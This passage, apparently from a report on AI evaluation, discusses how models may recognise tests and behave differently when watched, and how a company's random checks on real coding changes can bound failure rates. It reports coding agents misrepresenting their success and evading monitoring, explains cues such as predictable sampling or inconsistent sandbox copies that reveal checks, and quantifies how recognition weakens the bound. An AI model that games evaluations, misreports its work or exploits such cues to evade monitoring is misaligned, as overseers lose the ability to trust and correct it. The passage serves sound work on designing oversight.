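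These results give the software company a reason to distrust scores on invented changes and old labelled queries, which a model might recognise as tests. Making the tests more realistic may help only for a while. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a newer model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tests may be recognisable by their subject, because they involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

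Checks on real use avoid much of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Failures this common would show up quickly in a random sample of the company's traffic.

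The company checks real changes, and the program selects them only after the model has answered, so the measurements of test recognition don't show that a model could pick them out. But the company can easily lose this protection. If it reruns a selected change in a copy of its systems, small inconsistencies in the copy may reveal the check. Infobae describes this problem even in simulations that OpenAI builds from real conversations. Using a predictable random number generator or checking only on Mondays would also reveal the selection.

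Even imperfect recognition can weaken the limit considerably. Suppose the model fails only when it takes a change to be unchecked. It recognises 80% of checked changes, and wrongly treats 20% of unchecked ones as checked. Its failure rate on unchecked changes is then

(1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

times its rate on checked ones. A clean month would limit failures to about 0.4% instead of 0.1%, or 4,000 in a million answers. If the model recognised 99% of checked changes and was wrong about only 5% of the others, the factor would be 95 and the limit nearly 10%.

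The company should also avoid telling the model that some kinds of change are never checked. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports on ten models that chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Averaged across the values, they followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would.
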